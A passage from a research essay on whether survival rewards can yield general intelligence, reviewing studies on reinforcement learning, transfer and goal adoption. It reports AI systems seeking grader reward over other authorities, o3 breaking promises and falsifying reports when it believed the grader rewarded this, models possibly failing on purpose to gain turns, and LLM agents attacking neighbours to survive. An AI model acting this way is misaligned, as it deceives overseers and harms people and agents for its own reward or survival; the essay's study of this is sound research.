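Some of the improvement seems to transfer beyond games. On the 23 kinds of problem that were not games, accuracy at the 8,000-token limit rose from 48.52 to 58.12 per cent. But the improvement did not clearly extend to harder problems. The score on competition mathematics went from 78.55 to 78.42 per cent, and the scores on two sets of real software problems went from 9.60 to 7.20 per cent and from 7.99 to 8.85 per cent. None of these three changes is large enough to establish a gain or a loss.

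The experiment, like XLand, is limited as evidence about survival rewards because its games reward many different things, such as reaching an exit or solving a puzzle, and survival is the aim of only some of them.

### Keeping only what gains storage

Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing survival in *Survival is the Only Reward*. They let a 7-billion-parameter language model write and run programs in a sandbox of simulated computers, and kept a record of its behaviour for training only if that behaviour had gained the model usable storage space. They treat storage as a stand-in for survival because an agent with more space can keep more copies of itself and its data. They trained a new version of the model on the records they kept, let it produce more, and repeated this until they had thirteen versions.

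They did this with three identical copies of the model. From the sixth version onwards, the copies learned from different selections of records. The coding test, HumanEval, is a standard set of 164 programming problems. With four attempts at each problem, the original model solved 140.

| Records used for training | Share of space gained, relative to version 1 | HumanEval problems solved by version 13 |
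|---|---|---|
| All earlier versions | 5.4 times | 134 |
| The three most recent versions | 2.6 times | 135 |
| The three most successful versions | 1.3 times, after a peak of 2.7 | 131 |

All three copies became better at gaining space, although the third later lost most of its improvement. None became better at programming in general. Dodgson and colleagues take the coding scores as reassurance that the new skill had not come at the expense of older ones. The scores are disappointing for the survival argument, because the models had spent the whole experiment writing programs. A programming test was about as close to that practice as a different task could be, and they still did slightly worse on it.

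Later versions of the models also merged or abandoned many of the strategies that early versions had tried, and relied on a few that worked. Agents in Craftax similarly neglected skills that earned little reward.

One result looks more like general cleverness, though it may have a simpler explanation. From the sixth version onwards, the copy trained on all earlier records and the copy trained on the most successful versions failed at every first attempt at a program while collecting new records, even though more of their programs eventually ran than at the start. The copy trained on recent records still succeeded at first attempt 19 per cent of the time in its eleventh version. Dodgson and colleagues think the models had learned to fail on purpose, because an error message provides information and an extra turn. But the models may simply have learned to imitate failures in the records, because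 when a series of steps gained space, every step in it received equal credit, including failed programs that the model had gone on to correct.

The experiment is a weak test of survival as a reward for two reasons. The model's instructions stated that its goal was to find and free up space for future backups, so it did not have to learn this from the consequences of its actions. Its existence also did not depend on success, since the researchers kept training the third copy after its performance collapsed.

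The training method also affects the results. Dodgson and colleagues tried several reinforcement learning algorithms but found that training the model to imitate its own successful behaviour was more stable. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, imitation made the model worse at mathematics, while reinforcement learning on the same game made it better. The flat coding scores may therefore be due as much to the method as to the goal.

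### What base models can do with many attempts

Even where training on a game clearly improves performance on other problems, the ability may have been in the base model all along. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for such hidden ability by giving models many attempts at each problem. They counted a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeded, a measure known as pass@k. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is

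$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a test has ten problems. After reinforcement learning, a model always solves six of them and never solves the other four. The base model, before this training, could solve nine, but each only 5 per cent of the time. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 60 per cent and the base model 4.5 per cent. If a problem counts as solved when any attempt succeeds, the base model moves ahead at 22 attempts and scores about 89 per cent at 100. Reinforcement learning has made this model far more reliable but reduced the number of different problems it can solve.

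Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with models of up to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, the largest base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In a separate training run, accuracy on one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

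A model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 school-level problems that it rarely got right. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. Guessing is also unlikely to explain correct solutions in programming, where a solution has to pass a series of tests.

They conclude that the reinforcement learning they studied makes good solutions more frequent without adding new ones. Teaching a model with worked solutions from a stronger model, however, raised its score even with many attempts. Reinforcement learning shows the same pattern in ViGaL, where the original model eventually overtook the one trained on games when Xie and colleagues allowed many attempts at a mathematics test. The GlyphBench researchers allowed only three attempts per problem, too few to show whether the same would happen with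 their model.

However, the measure sets no natural limit on the number of attempts. If enough are allowed, a forager that enters random codes counts as already able to open the locked food store, because it would succeed about once in ten billion attempts. Yet making it succeed reliably would be a real gain in ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this problem and reply that they used at most about a thousand attempts, which is well within practical reach.

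### Longer training and new procedures

Some researchers replied that the training had been too short. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) describes a 2025 project called ProRL, which trained for longer and reported solving problems that its base model could not solve even with extensive sampling. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives evidence for both sides. After short training, a small model newly solved 29 school mathematics problems, but the base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. Short training mainly taught the model to lay out its work in a way that drew on abilities it already had, while longer training could modestly improve its reasoning.

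Nobody can be sure what an ordinary language model's pretraining data contained. Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided this problem by pretraining a small model themselves on strings of letters and rules for rewriting them. One rule might allow the model to replace "ae" with "c", and another "bc" with "a". The pretraining data contained only single steps of this kind, one after another. In the reinforcement learning task, the model had to reduce a long string to one particular letter, and it received a reward only if it ended on that letter. Its answer was limited to 256 tokens, which was too short for all the steps that the harder problems needed.

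On the two hardest levels, the base model solved no problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine steps, for example by replacing "bae" with "a" instead of going through "bc". Because the researchers knew all the rules, they could check that these shortcuts were valid. The shortcuts became more common than single steps after about 12,500 rounds of training, which may help explain why shorter experiments find less.

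Abdulsalam and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with training a model to imitate its own successful attempts, as Dodgson and colleagues did. Imitation worked faster at first but soon stopped helping, and it produced many invalid shortcuts. Their reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), also learns from failures. Suppose the model makes $G$ attempts at a problem and $n$ succeed. If a certain kind of step appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures, the algorithm makes that step more or less common according to the sign of

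$$\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

For example, a pointless step that appears in half the successes and three-quarters of the failures becomes rarer. A model trained only to imitate successes has no failures to compare them with, so it learns the pointless step as part of a good solution.

The researchers then found similar behaviour in an ordinary language model with 4 billion parameters, which had to simplify logic circuits in a limited space. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of four difficulty levels within 16 attempts. Before the training, it had rarely solved any of these, even with 1,024 attempts. It also used a shortcut that the training had never demonstrated or required, and did so correctly in seven of nine cases.

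This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can build procedures that the base model almost never produces, but they are compressed versions of things the model already knew how to do. The problems were hard because the answers had to be short, and the base model might have solved more of them with more space. The result also depended on pretraining, since the model never reliably learned the shortcuts when the pretraining data rarely contained several reductions in a row, even if single reductions were just as common.

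Evidence from inside trained models supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that have no link to reasoning early in reinforcement learning but a clear one by the end. The paper describes them as new abilities, but they could also be more reliable ways of producing solutions that the base model already found occasionally.

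### Why the answer depends on the base model

By late 2026 the two sides disagreed less than the titles of their papers suggest. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that whether reinforcement learning creates ability depends on what the base model can already do. In Qu's account, a model may have the component skills for a task yet never produce a complete solution.

Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, starting again from zero after nine. Applied in that order, they turn 41725 into 17254 and then into 47254. Qu taught small language models each operation separately until they were almost perfect, gave some of them a few examples of the two in combination, and then used reinforcement learning on problems that required two to four steps. One of the models had these results:

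| Earlier examples of combinations | Solved in one attempt, before → after | Solved within 64 attempts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| 300 | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |

Although the model had mastered both operations, without any examples of combining them it never solved a complete problem, so it received no reward and learned nothing. With 100 examples, it solved a few problems, and reinforcement learning then made it much more reliable and greatly increased the range of problems it could solve. With 300, it could already solve most of the problems in some attempts, and reinforcement learning mainly made it more reliable, much as Yue and colleagues found.

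A second model gave the same result without examples, but a third improved from zero to about 48 per cent. Qu found that this third model had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once before reinforcement learning began, and these few chance successes were enough to start the improvement. The models were small and the task was artificial, and Qu has not shown that testing the component skills improves predictions beyond counting complete solutions.

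*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning can help create ability, but attributes the new ability to rewards combined with search, interaction or new information. This is compatible with the survival argument, because a model living in a changing world also sees the results of its actions, whereas a model answering mathematics problems receives little information beyond whether each answer was right. Yue and colleagues suggest that the lack of such interaction may explain their findings.

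### What a fair test of the survival claim would need

The reward should depend only on how long the model stays alive, in a world where its early actions affect its later chances of survival. The instructions should explain what the model can see and do without suggesting strategies or telling it to survive. Comparing this experiment with a second version that states the goal would measure how much of the model's performance comes from the instructions and how much from the reward.

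Before training, the researchers should measure the base model's component skills and let it make many complete attempts at the problems that will later test transfer. Qu recommends recording such measurements and the resulting predictions in advance. Qu also proposes giving the model the first part of a correct solution to see whether it can finish, which helps show whether the model lacks a skill or has trouble combining skills.

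Other copies of the model should train in the same worlds for the same number of episodes, one with random rewards, as in ViGaL, and another with rewards for something unrelated to survival. If the comparison includes mathematics training, it should supply new problems as steadily as the game supplies new worlds. Each condition needs several training runs. The final tests should use several limits on answer length, so that a model can't appear more intelligent just because it has learned to finish within the limit. They should also allow enough attempts to show whether the base model catches up.

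Pretraining is the hardest part to control. If a model trained on much of the internet becomes better at mathematics after learning to survive, even perfect comparisons would leave some doubt about where the mathematical ability came from. Researchers could follow Abdulsalam and colleagues in controlling the pretraining, giving a series of models less and less human-made text before the same survival training. Survival training would account for much of the gains on other tasks if they persisted as the text was reduced, but if they disappeared, it would mostly be bringing out what the models had learned from the text.

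A model with very little pretraining might also fail simply because it never succeeded at anything, as Qu's models did without examples. This is less likely with survival rewards than with rewards for correct answers, because a model that lives for twelve steps earns more than one that lives for ten, whereas a nearly correct answer usually earns nothing. But the problem remains for behavior such as storing food for the winter, which brings no benefit until the model has gathered the food, hidden it and found it again.

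## Whether an agent trained for one goal can take up others

General intelligence is the ability to achieve many goals, but a survival reward trains an agent to pursue only one. A foraging agent may learn to recognise plants, remember routes and avoid predators, and still be unable to stack stones when someone asks it to.

The forager has no input for goals, so it cannot receive the request. Someone could change its reward and retrain it, but some of what it has learned would not help. A value function that assigns 40 to the cave and 12 to the beach predicts only how well the forager will survive from each place, which doesn't help it find the flat stones.

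A language model can receive a new goal as text, so researchers can train one for a single goal and then check whether it still responds when they ask for something else.

### Poisoned apples

Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2025), in *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to play Snake on a ten-by-ten board with five apples and a rival snake that moved at random. Each apple added 1 point, and a collision subtracted 3 points and ended the game. They repeated the training eight times, and the results varied widely. The average score rose from −2.61 to −1.49, and the best run reached 0.45. A specialised network trained on the same game with an older algorithm, DQN (deep Q-network), scored 4.58.

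They then tested both kinds of player on Frozen Lake, a game neither had practised. The player must cross a four-by-four grid of ice without falling into a hole, and earns 1 point for reaching the goal. In the slippery version, a move goes in the chosen direction only a third of the time and otherwise goes sideways. The language model from the best Snake run scored 0.32, compared with 0.17 for the specialised network and 0.02 for the base model. This is some evidence of transfer, but the average over all eight runs was only 0.13. The specialised network was also a weak comparison, because it had not encountered ice in training and, unlike the language model, could not read the rules.

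In another test, Dilkes and colleagues returned to Snake but deducted a point for each apple eaten. The instructions stated this and told the model to avoid apples for as long as possible. The model from the best run did considerably worse than the base model, but across all eight runs the average score fell only from −3.30 to −3.51, well within the variation between runs.

The base model also did poorly on this version. A snake that avoided both apples and collisions would score zero, and the base model's −3.30 is close to the score for crashing almost at once. A snake that lives longer has more chances to eat an apple by accident, so the trained model's lower score may partly reflect better survival. Dilkes and colleagues think training had made the habit of seeking apples too strong for the instructions to override.

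Their explanation is plausible, because nothing in the training encouraged the model to read the rule about apples. The instructions in training always said an apple was worth a point, so a model that ignored them and collected apples earned as much as one that checked. If the rule changed from game to game and the rewards changed with it, a model that checked would earn more. The model was very small by 2026 standards, so the result illustrates how training can make a model less flexible but doesn't establish a limit on current systems.

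### The coin at the end of the level

An agent may also have learned a different goal from the one its designers intended. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation when the agent's skills still work in a new situation but serve the wrong goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the classic example from Langosco and colleagues (2022), who rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in a video game. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent could still get past the obstacles, but it often ran past the coin.

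A forager rewarded for staying alive might similarly learn to keep its energy high rather than to survive, because on its island the two usually go together. Its behaviour would show which goal it had learned only when the two conflicted, for instance if it had to choose between a full berry bush and higher ground during a flood. So even if a survival reward produces a capable agent, that agent may not pursue survival.

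Varying the coin's position from level to level would discourage this mistake. But some unintended goals earn a high reward in every training environment, and more variety does not remove those.

### Learning to please the grader

One such goal is reward itself. During training, a grader (usually another program) scores a language model's answers. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. In one of their examples, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

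Such cases are hard to interpret because a model may act on its beliefs about the grader without writing them down, or may change its behaviour because it recognises the test. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs directly. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, stating that the grader preferred one style of code and another authority preferred the opposite style. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. If each copy then writes code in the style it associates with the grader, the model gives more weight to the grader's wishes than to the other authority's.

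They applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Besides the grader, the authorities were the users, OpenAI's leadership and an imaginary European law. On average across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader grew during the run, while the balance among the other three changed comparatively little.

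The largest differences came from a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then complete its task only by breaking the promise. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty. The other had learned that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished.

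| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded task completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was much more honest than the early one when it believed that honesty was to its advantage, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. The same pattern appeared in a second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports.

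The evidence for the trend is weaker elsewhere. Of the four main coding tests, two showed a clear rise and two gave mixed results. When Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular authority, it usually identified the right authority, but it often failed for the model trained to please users. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect by testing the open model Olmo 3 before and after its reinforcement learning, but did not find it. The growth of reward-seeking in o3 is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but not that it always does.

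A reward-seeking agent can take up other goals, but in a peculiar way. The late version of o3 readily changed its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader changed, whereas the apple-seeking snake did not change its behaviour when its instructions changed. This version of o3 could adopt almost any goal it thought would be rewarded, but it might not adopt a goal just because a user or developer asked it to.

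### Why varied training may favour one broad strategy

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues try to explain mathematically why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate training pressures that make a trait spread or disappear. It predicts that, with computation held fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

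The more environments a model trains in, the greater the advantage of a strategy that works everywhere over a habit that works in only one. Suppose a model trains for 10,000 episodes, split evenly among its environments. With ten environments, a habit that works in only one of them can be reinforced up to 1,000 times. With a thousand environments, the limit is ten. A strategy that works everywhere can be reinforced in all 10,000 episodes in both cases.

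An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model in which reward-seeking prevails if training is varied enough, even if it is very rare at the start. Each tenfold drop in its initial frequency multiplies the variety required by about the same factor. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that the assumptions behind this argument also make several other simple goals plausible.

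Traits other than reward seeking can also generalise across tasks. Sound arithmetic and careful planning are useful in many environments, and OpenAI reports that reinforcing a set of beneficial traits improved models' behaviour more broadly. Which traits become common depends on what the grader rewards and how varied the tasks are.

If the argument carries over to survival rewards, training in varied worlds would make the forager more flexible in how it survives, but might also establish survival more firmly as its goal. On a single island, the forager can get by with habits such as following the stream. Across thousands of different islands, it would get little practice at those habits, so training should favour working out what will keep it alive in each new place. Nobody has tested this, since none of these studies used a survival reward.

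### Language models facing scarcity

Language models sometimes act as if they wanted to survive even though nobody has rewarded them for surviving. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put eight models into a simulation based on Sugarscape, a classic model of agents competing for food. Agents on a 30 by 30 grid use 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, gain 50 from a food source, and die when they run out. They can share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The instructions explained these rules but gave no goal.

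When food was plentiful, the agents gathered it and reproduced. Masumori and Ikegami then placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. In some trials, they added a sentence to the instructions telling the model that it was a player in a simulation game. In a separate experiment, they told the agent to collect a treasure to the north and put a strip of deadly poison in the way.

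| Model | Attacked the other agent | Attacked when told it was a game | Obeyed the order to cross the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |

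When there was a safe path to the treasure, every model except GPT-4o-mini always obeyed. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that some models have genuine survival instincts. They see GPT-4o's restraint in the game as a sign that its earlier attacks were more than play.

The results fit a single drive to survive rather poorly. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials but always walked into the poison when ordered to. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually avoided the poison, but it never attacked and gave energy away in 83.3 per cent of the default trials. An agent might also refuse to cross the poison because it could not collect the treasure if it died. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked five times without the extra sentence and once with it, and chance alone would produce a difference that large, in either direction, about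 8 per cent of the time.

Masumori and Ikegami offer another explanation, that the models were reproducing patterns from human writing. People often write about hunger, danger and competition, so a model that learns to predict human text also learns how people act when they are starving. The wording of the experiment may have prompted such patterns without stating a goal. The agents read in their instructions that they could "die" and could "attack and kill", and each agent's status report listed its descendants and the number of steps it had survived. Milder words for attacking produced similar behaviour in preliminary tests. The experiment doesn't establish whether the models also had something like a goal of their own, but it does show that survival-like behaviour in a language model need not come from a survival reward.

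Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, did tell their agents to survive, and varied what else they should aim for. Five small language models shared a simulated world for 30 days. They earned energy by answering exam questions, for 200, 500 or 800 units according to difficulty, and paid for every token they generated:

$$C = 0.015 \times T \times \sqrt{S}$$

Here $C$ is the energy used, $T$ is the number of tokens and $S$ is the model's size in billions of parameters. A 2,000-token answer uses 60 units of energy for a model with 4 billion parameters and 90 units for a model with 9 billion. An agent that ran out of energy shut down until another agent donated some. In one condition each agent had instructions to maximise its own energy, and in the other to maximise the group's total.

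| Model | Days active, own energy | Days active, group's energy | Share of actions spent donating, group's energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.0 | 23.8 | 29% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.0 | 28.8 | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 19.2 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 10.4 | 0% |

Agents with the selfish goal never donated. With the shared goal, the smaller models repeatedly revived the two larger ones, and two of the smaller models sometimes ran out of energy. When Hansen and colleagues removed the extra energy use for larger models, nobody shut down and nobody donated, so the donations seem to have been rescues rather than a general habit of sharing. The agents rarely harmed each other directly. They could make a job worthless using little energy, but only one model did so, four times in all and only with the selfish goal.

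Changing one sentence therefore changed what the agents did, without further training and even at some risk to their survival. But they pursued the new goal badly. The rescued models used more energy than they earned, and with the shared goal no agent earned as much as it used. Together, the five agents were active for an average of 112 of a possible 150 days, compared with 109 when each looked after itself. Hansen and colleagues ran each condition only five times, so the small differences mean little.

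These agents could take up a new goal stated in a sentence because they had learned from human text and had been trained to follow instructions. An agent trained only with a survival reward would have to learn that ability from its environment.

### Serving others in order to survive

Defenders of survival rewards can reply that an agent would learn to take up other goals in a rich enough world. Suppose people live on the forager's island and pay it in berries for doing jobs. One day they want stones stacked, the next day they want water carried, and the requests never repeat exactly. A forager that depends on these berries has to understand the requests and learn new tasks quickly, so taking up other people's goals would be a way of staying alive. Masumori and Ikegami expect a similar process among artificial agents, in which those that fit in with society gain resources and support.

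Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, give a mathematical version of part of this reply. In their model, copies of an agent have to choose between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct. In each generation the environment rewards one of these choices, and it is the same one for every copy. Copies that made the rewarded choice reproduce, and the others leave no descendants. If the environment rewards the task in a share $p$ of generations, each successful copy leaves $m$ new ones, and a share $q$ of the copies choose the task, then the population's long-run growth rate is

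$$g(q) = \log m + p \log q + (1-p)\log(1-q)$$

The population's long-run growth rate is highest when $q$, the share of copies that choose the task, equals $p$, the chance that the environment rewards the task. Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80 per cent of generations and conduct in the rest, and each successful copy leaves two new ones. A population that splits 80 to 20 between task and conduct grows by about 21 per cent per generation in the long run, while one that splits evenly stays the same size. If every copy chooses the task, the population doubles each generation until the first one that rewards conduct, when it dies out, so its chance of lasting 20 generations is about 1 per cent.

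An agent that cares only about its task can disappear from a world that sometimes rewards good conduct. Giving the task and good conduct fixed weights doesn't solve the problem, because a valuable enough task will outweigh good conduct even where people never reward misconduct. Brennan and colleagues show that an agent can learn the right balance by counting what the environment has rewarded in each situation.

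Later training can undo what such an agent has learned. Suppose an agent starts with one imaginary case favouring the task and one favouring good conduct, then sees 100 real cases in which people reward only good conduct. It will choose the task in about 1 per cent of similar cases. If it then trains where only the task is rewarded, ten cases raise that share to about 10 per cent, and 100 raise it to half. More experience of good conduct makes a full reversal slower, and a limited memory makes it faster.

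The model supports the claim that survival can depend on serving others, but it doesn't show how an agent would become able to serve them. Its agents have only two actions and can perform both from the start. The forager, by contrast, would have to learn what "stack the stones" means, and each new job would have to be similar enough to earlier ones that the forager could earn its first berries from it. The people would also have to vary their requests. If they asked it to stack stones every day, the forager could learn that routine and ignore what they said, as the Snake player could ignore the rule about apples.

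The outcome also depends on how the agent is rewarded. Brennan and colleagues warn that an environment that rewards bad conduct will teach it just as effectively as good conduct. A forager that could steal the berries, or make a poor pile of stones look sound, would have no reason to do the job properly. Højmark and colleagues raise the related concern that a model that pleases its graders for the sake of some other goal has no reason to continue once they can no longer affect that goal. Likewise, a forager that worked only for food would have no reason to keep stacking stones once it had planted its own berries.

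## How the most capable systems of 2026 were built

Developers built the broadest AI systems of 2026 by first training a model to predict huge amounts of human text, and then using reinforcement learning to improve its work on tasks such as mathematics and programming. They did not build any of these systems by teaching an agent to stay alive. The best-known systems that learned from reward alone became superhuman, but each at only one game. The systems trained on text are far more capable than any agent that researchers have trained in a survival world, although the systems differ in too many ways for this comparison to serve as a controlled experiment.

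### Superhuman play from reward alone

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself. It started with the rules and a neural network whose connection strengths were random, and its reward was 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The network suggested promising moves and estimated who would win, and a search procedure used both to look further ahead. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search chose and the result of the game. As the network improved, the search became stronger and produced better games to learn from, and the opponent improved at the same rate, as in hide-and-seek.

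After nine hours of training on thousands of specialised processors, AlphaZero played 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs. It won 155 and lost six (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play*).

Human examples may even have held such programs back. Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that removing human data and learning only through self-play raised the rating of DeepMind's Go program from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. (Both work for Sequoia Capital, which has invested in Silver's company.) That comparison exaggerates the effect, because the later program, AlphaGo Zero, also had a better network and a better search. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) includes a closer comparison, with a version that used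 the same learning algorithm but started from human games and hand-designed features. AlphaGo Zero still led that version by 327 points, 5,185 to 4,858, which corresponds to winning about 87 per cent of games.

But AlphaZero was one learning algorithm that produced three separate players, because DeepMind trained a new network from scratch for each game. The chess network chose among 4,672 possible moves on a board of 64 squares, and the Go network among 362 on a board of 361 points, so the chess network could not accept a Go position as input. Like the forager, which has no input for goals, it could not attempt a new task. Its narrowness was therefore partly a design decision. MuZero, a successor from 2020, learned to predict the effects of its moves without being given the rules, but DeepMind again trained it separately for each game.

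Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), list similar successes in backgammon, poker, StarCraft II, simulated car racing and the cooling of data centres. They acknowledge that such agents did not get from simulations, with closed problems and precisely defined rewards, to the open-ended problems of the real world. None of these environments was rich in the sense that the reward-is-enough hypothesis requires, since an agent can win at chess, for example, without using language or tools or making friends.

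### What reinforcement learning added to a pretrained model

The Chinese company DeepSeek came close to applying AlphaZero's training method to a language model. Developers usually show a pretrained model many worked solutions before they begin reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped that step for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It rewarded the model for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format.

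During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on a set of problems from the American mathematics competition AIME rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent with one attempt per problem. Accuracy reached 86.7 per cent when DeepSeek took the most common of many answers to each problem. The model's answers also became much longer, and it rechecked its steps more often. A simple reward therefore improved the model a great deal, but the base model had already learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the base model sometimes rechecked its work before any reinforcement learning.

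DeepSeek also tried the recipe on a smaller base model with 32 billion parameters, which reached 47.0 per cent. The same base model reached 72.6 per cent when it was trained instead on solutions from the larger DeepSeek-R1. The reward that made the larger model excellent therefore left the smaller one well short of what it could learn from examples. This fits the evidence that the gains from reinforcement learning depend on the base model.

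Without pretraining, reinforcement learning would probably never have started to work. DeepSeek's model chooses each token from about 128,000. A network with random connections would produce any particular sequence of three tokens about once in two million billion attempts, and a correct answer in the right format is longer than three tokens. AlphaZero did not have this problem, because two players who move at random still finish their games, and whenever one of them wins, the network learns something about which positions are good.

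Even random moves earn a forager some survival reward, so it can begin to learn without any human data. But it is as unlikely as an untrained language model to produce a useful sentence by chance. To learn language from survival rewards, it needs a world that rewards much smaller steps toward language, such as a cry that makes another forager look up.

R1-Zero's reward also left out things that users care about. Its answers mixed languages and were hard to read. For DeepSeek-R1, the version intended for general use, the company started training on a few thousand readable examples and later added other kinds of tasks.

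### Language models in unfamiliar worlds

ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether a model can cope in a world it has to explore, which good results on mathematics problems don't show. The player receives no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal from the effects of its actions. The score takes into account how many actions the player needs compared with people, so a model that eventually stumbles on the solution gets little credit. This is close to the definition of intelligence used by Chollet, who helped create the test and defines it as learning new tasks efficiently.

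When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the games in March 2026, people could solve all of them and the leading language models scored under 1 per cent. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). It scored 100 per cent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup.

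These scores are strong evidence that systems built on human text can learn the rules of new worlds, but weaker evidence about how the systems became so good at it. The companies could have trained their models on many similar games between March and November, and some of the improvement would then come from practice at a familiar kind of task. Even then, the models would have been rewarded for solving games. None of these results depends on a reward for survival.

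Craftax requires a player to stay alive for much longer. *GlyphBench* had language models play the full game without training them on it. It compared three ways of presenting the same scene: Craftax's original text, a picture, and a grid of characters with a legend. It also tested a "guided memory" that kept a short record of the model's plans, landmarks and recent actions and gave the model advice for its current floor. The model chose one action at a time and could not write a program to play for it.

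| Model and setup | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, original text, high reasoning effort | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, picture, high reasoning effort | 3.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, character grid, high reasoning effort | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, character grid, maximum effort | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, character grid, maximum effort | 51.4% |

All five rows are for runs that used the guided memory. The results for Sol are averages over five episodes, but Astra played only one, which the researchers describe as exploratory. Astra scored 51.4 per cent, or about 116 of 226 points, nearly three times the average of the best agents trained from scratch. One episode isn't enough to establish Astra's average score, but it shows that a language model can make substantial progress in Craftax.

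The comparison isn't quite fair to the agents trained from scratch. The guided memory gave Astra advice about each floor, and its training data may also have included descriptions of Craftax, which Matthews and colleagues had published two years earlier. The format also mattered, since Sol earned 38 times as much reward from the character grid as from the original text, in the same world with the same rules. But the setup explains only part of Astra's result, because Sol had the same guidance and character grid at the same effort and earned less than a third as much.

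In the survival argument, an agent becomes generally capable by learning to survive. Astra's developers instead gave it broad abilities first, by other means, and it then used them to find food, make tools and avoid being killed. The agents trained from scratch had practised in Craftax, some for billions of steps, and could do little outside the game. So an agent doesn't need a survival reward to become good at survival, or to become fairly general.

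The success of language models doesn't refute the hypothesis, because two routes could lead to the same abilities. Survival also contributed indirectly to the models' abilities, since natural selection shaped the brains of the people who wrote their training text. A model that learns from this text gains some of the results of natural selection without going through it. Its success shows that imitation can be a shortcut, but leaves open whether a machine could develop the same abilities from survival rewards without human text.

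### The case for learning from experience

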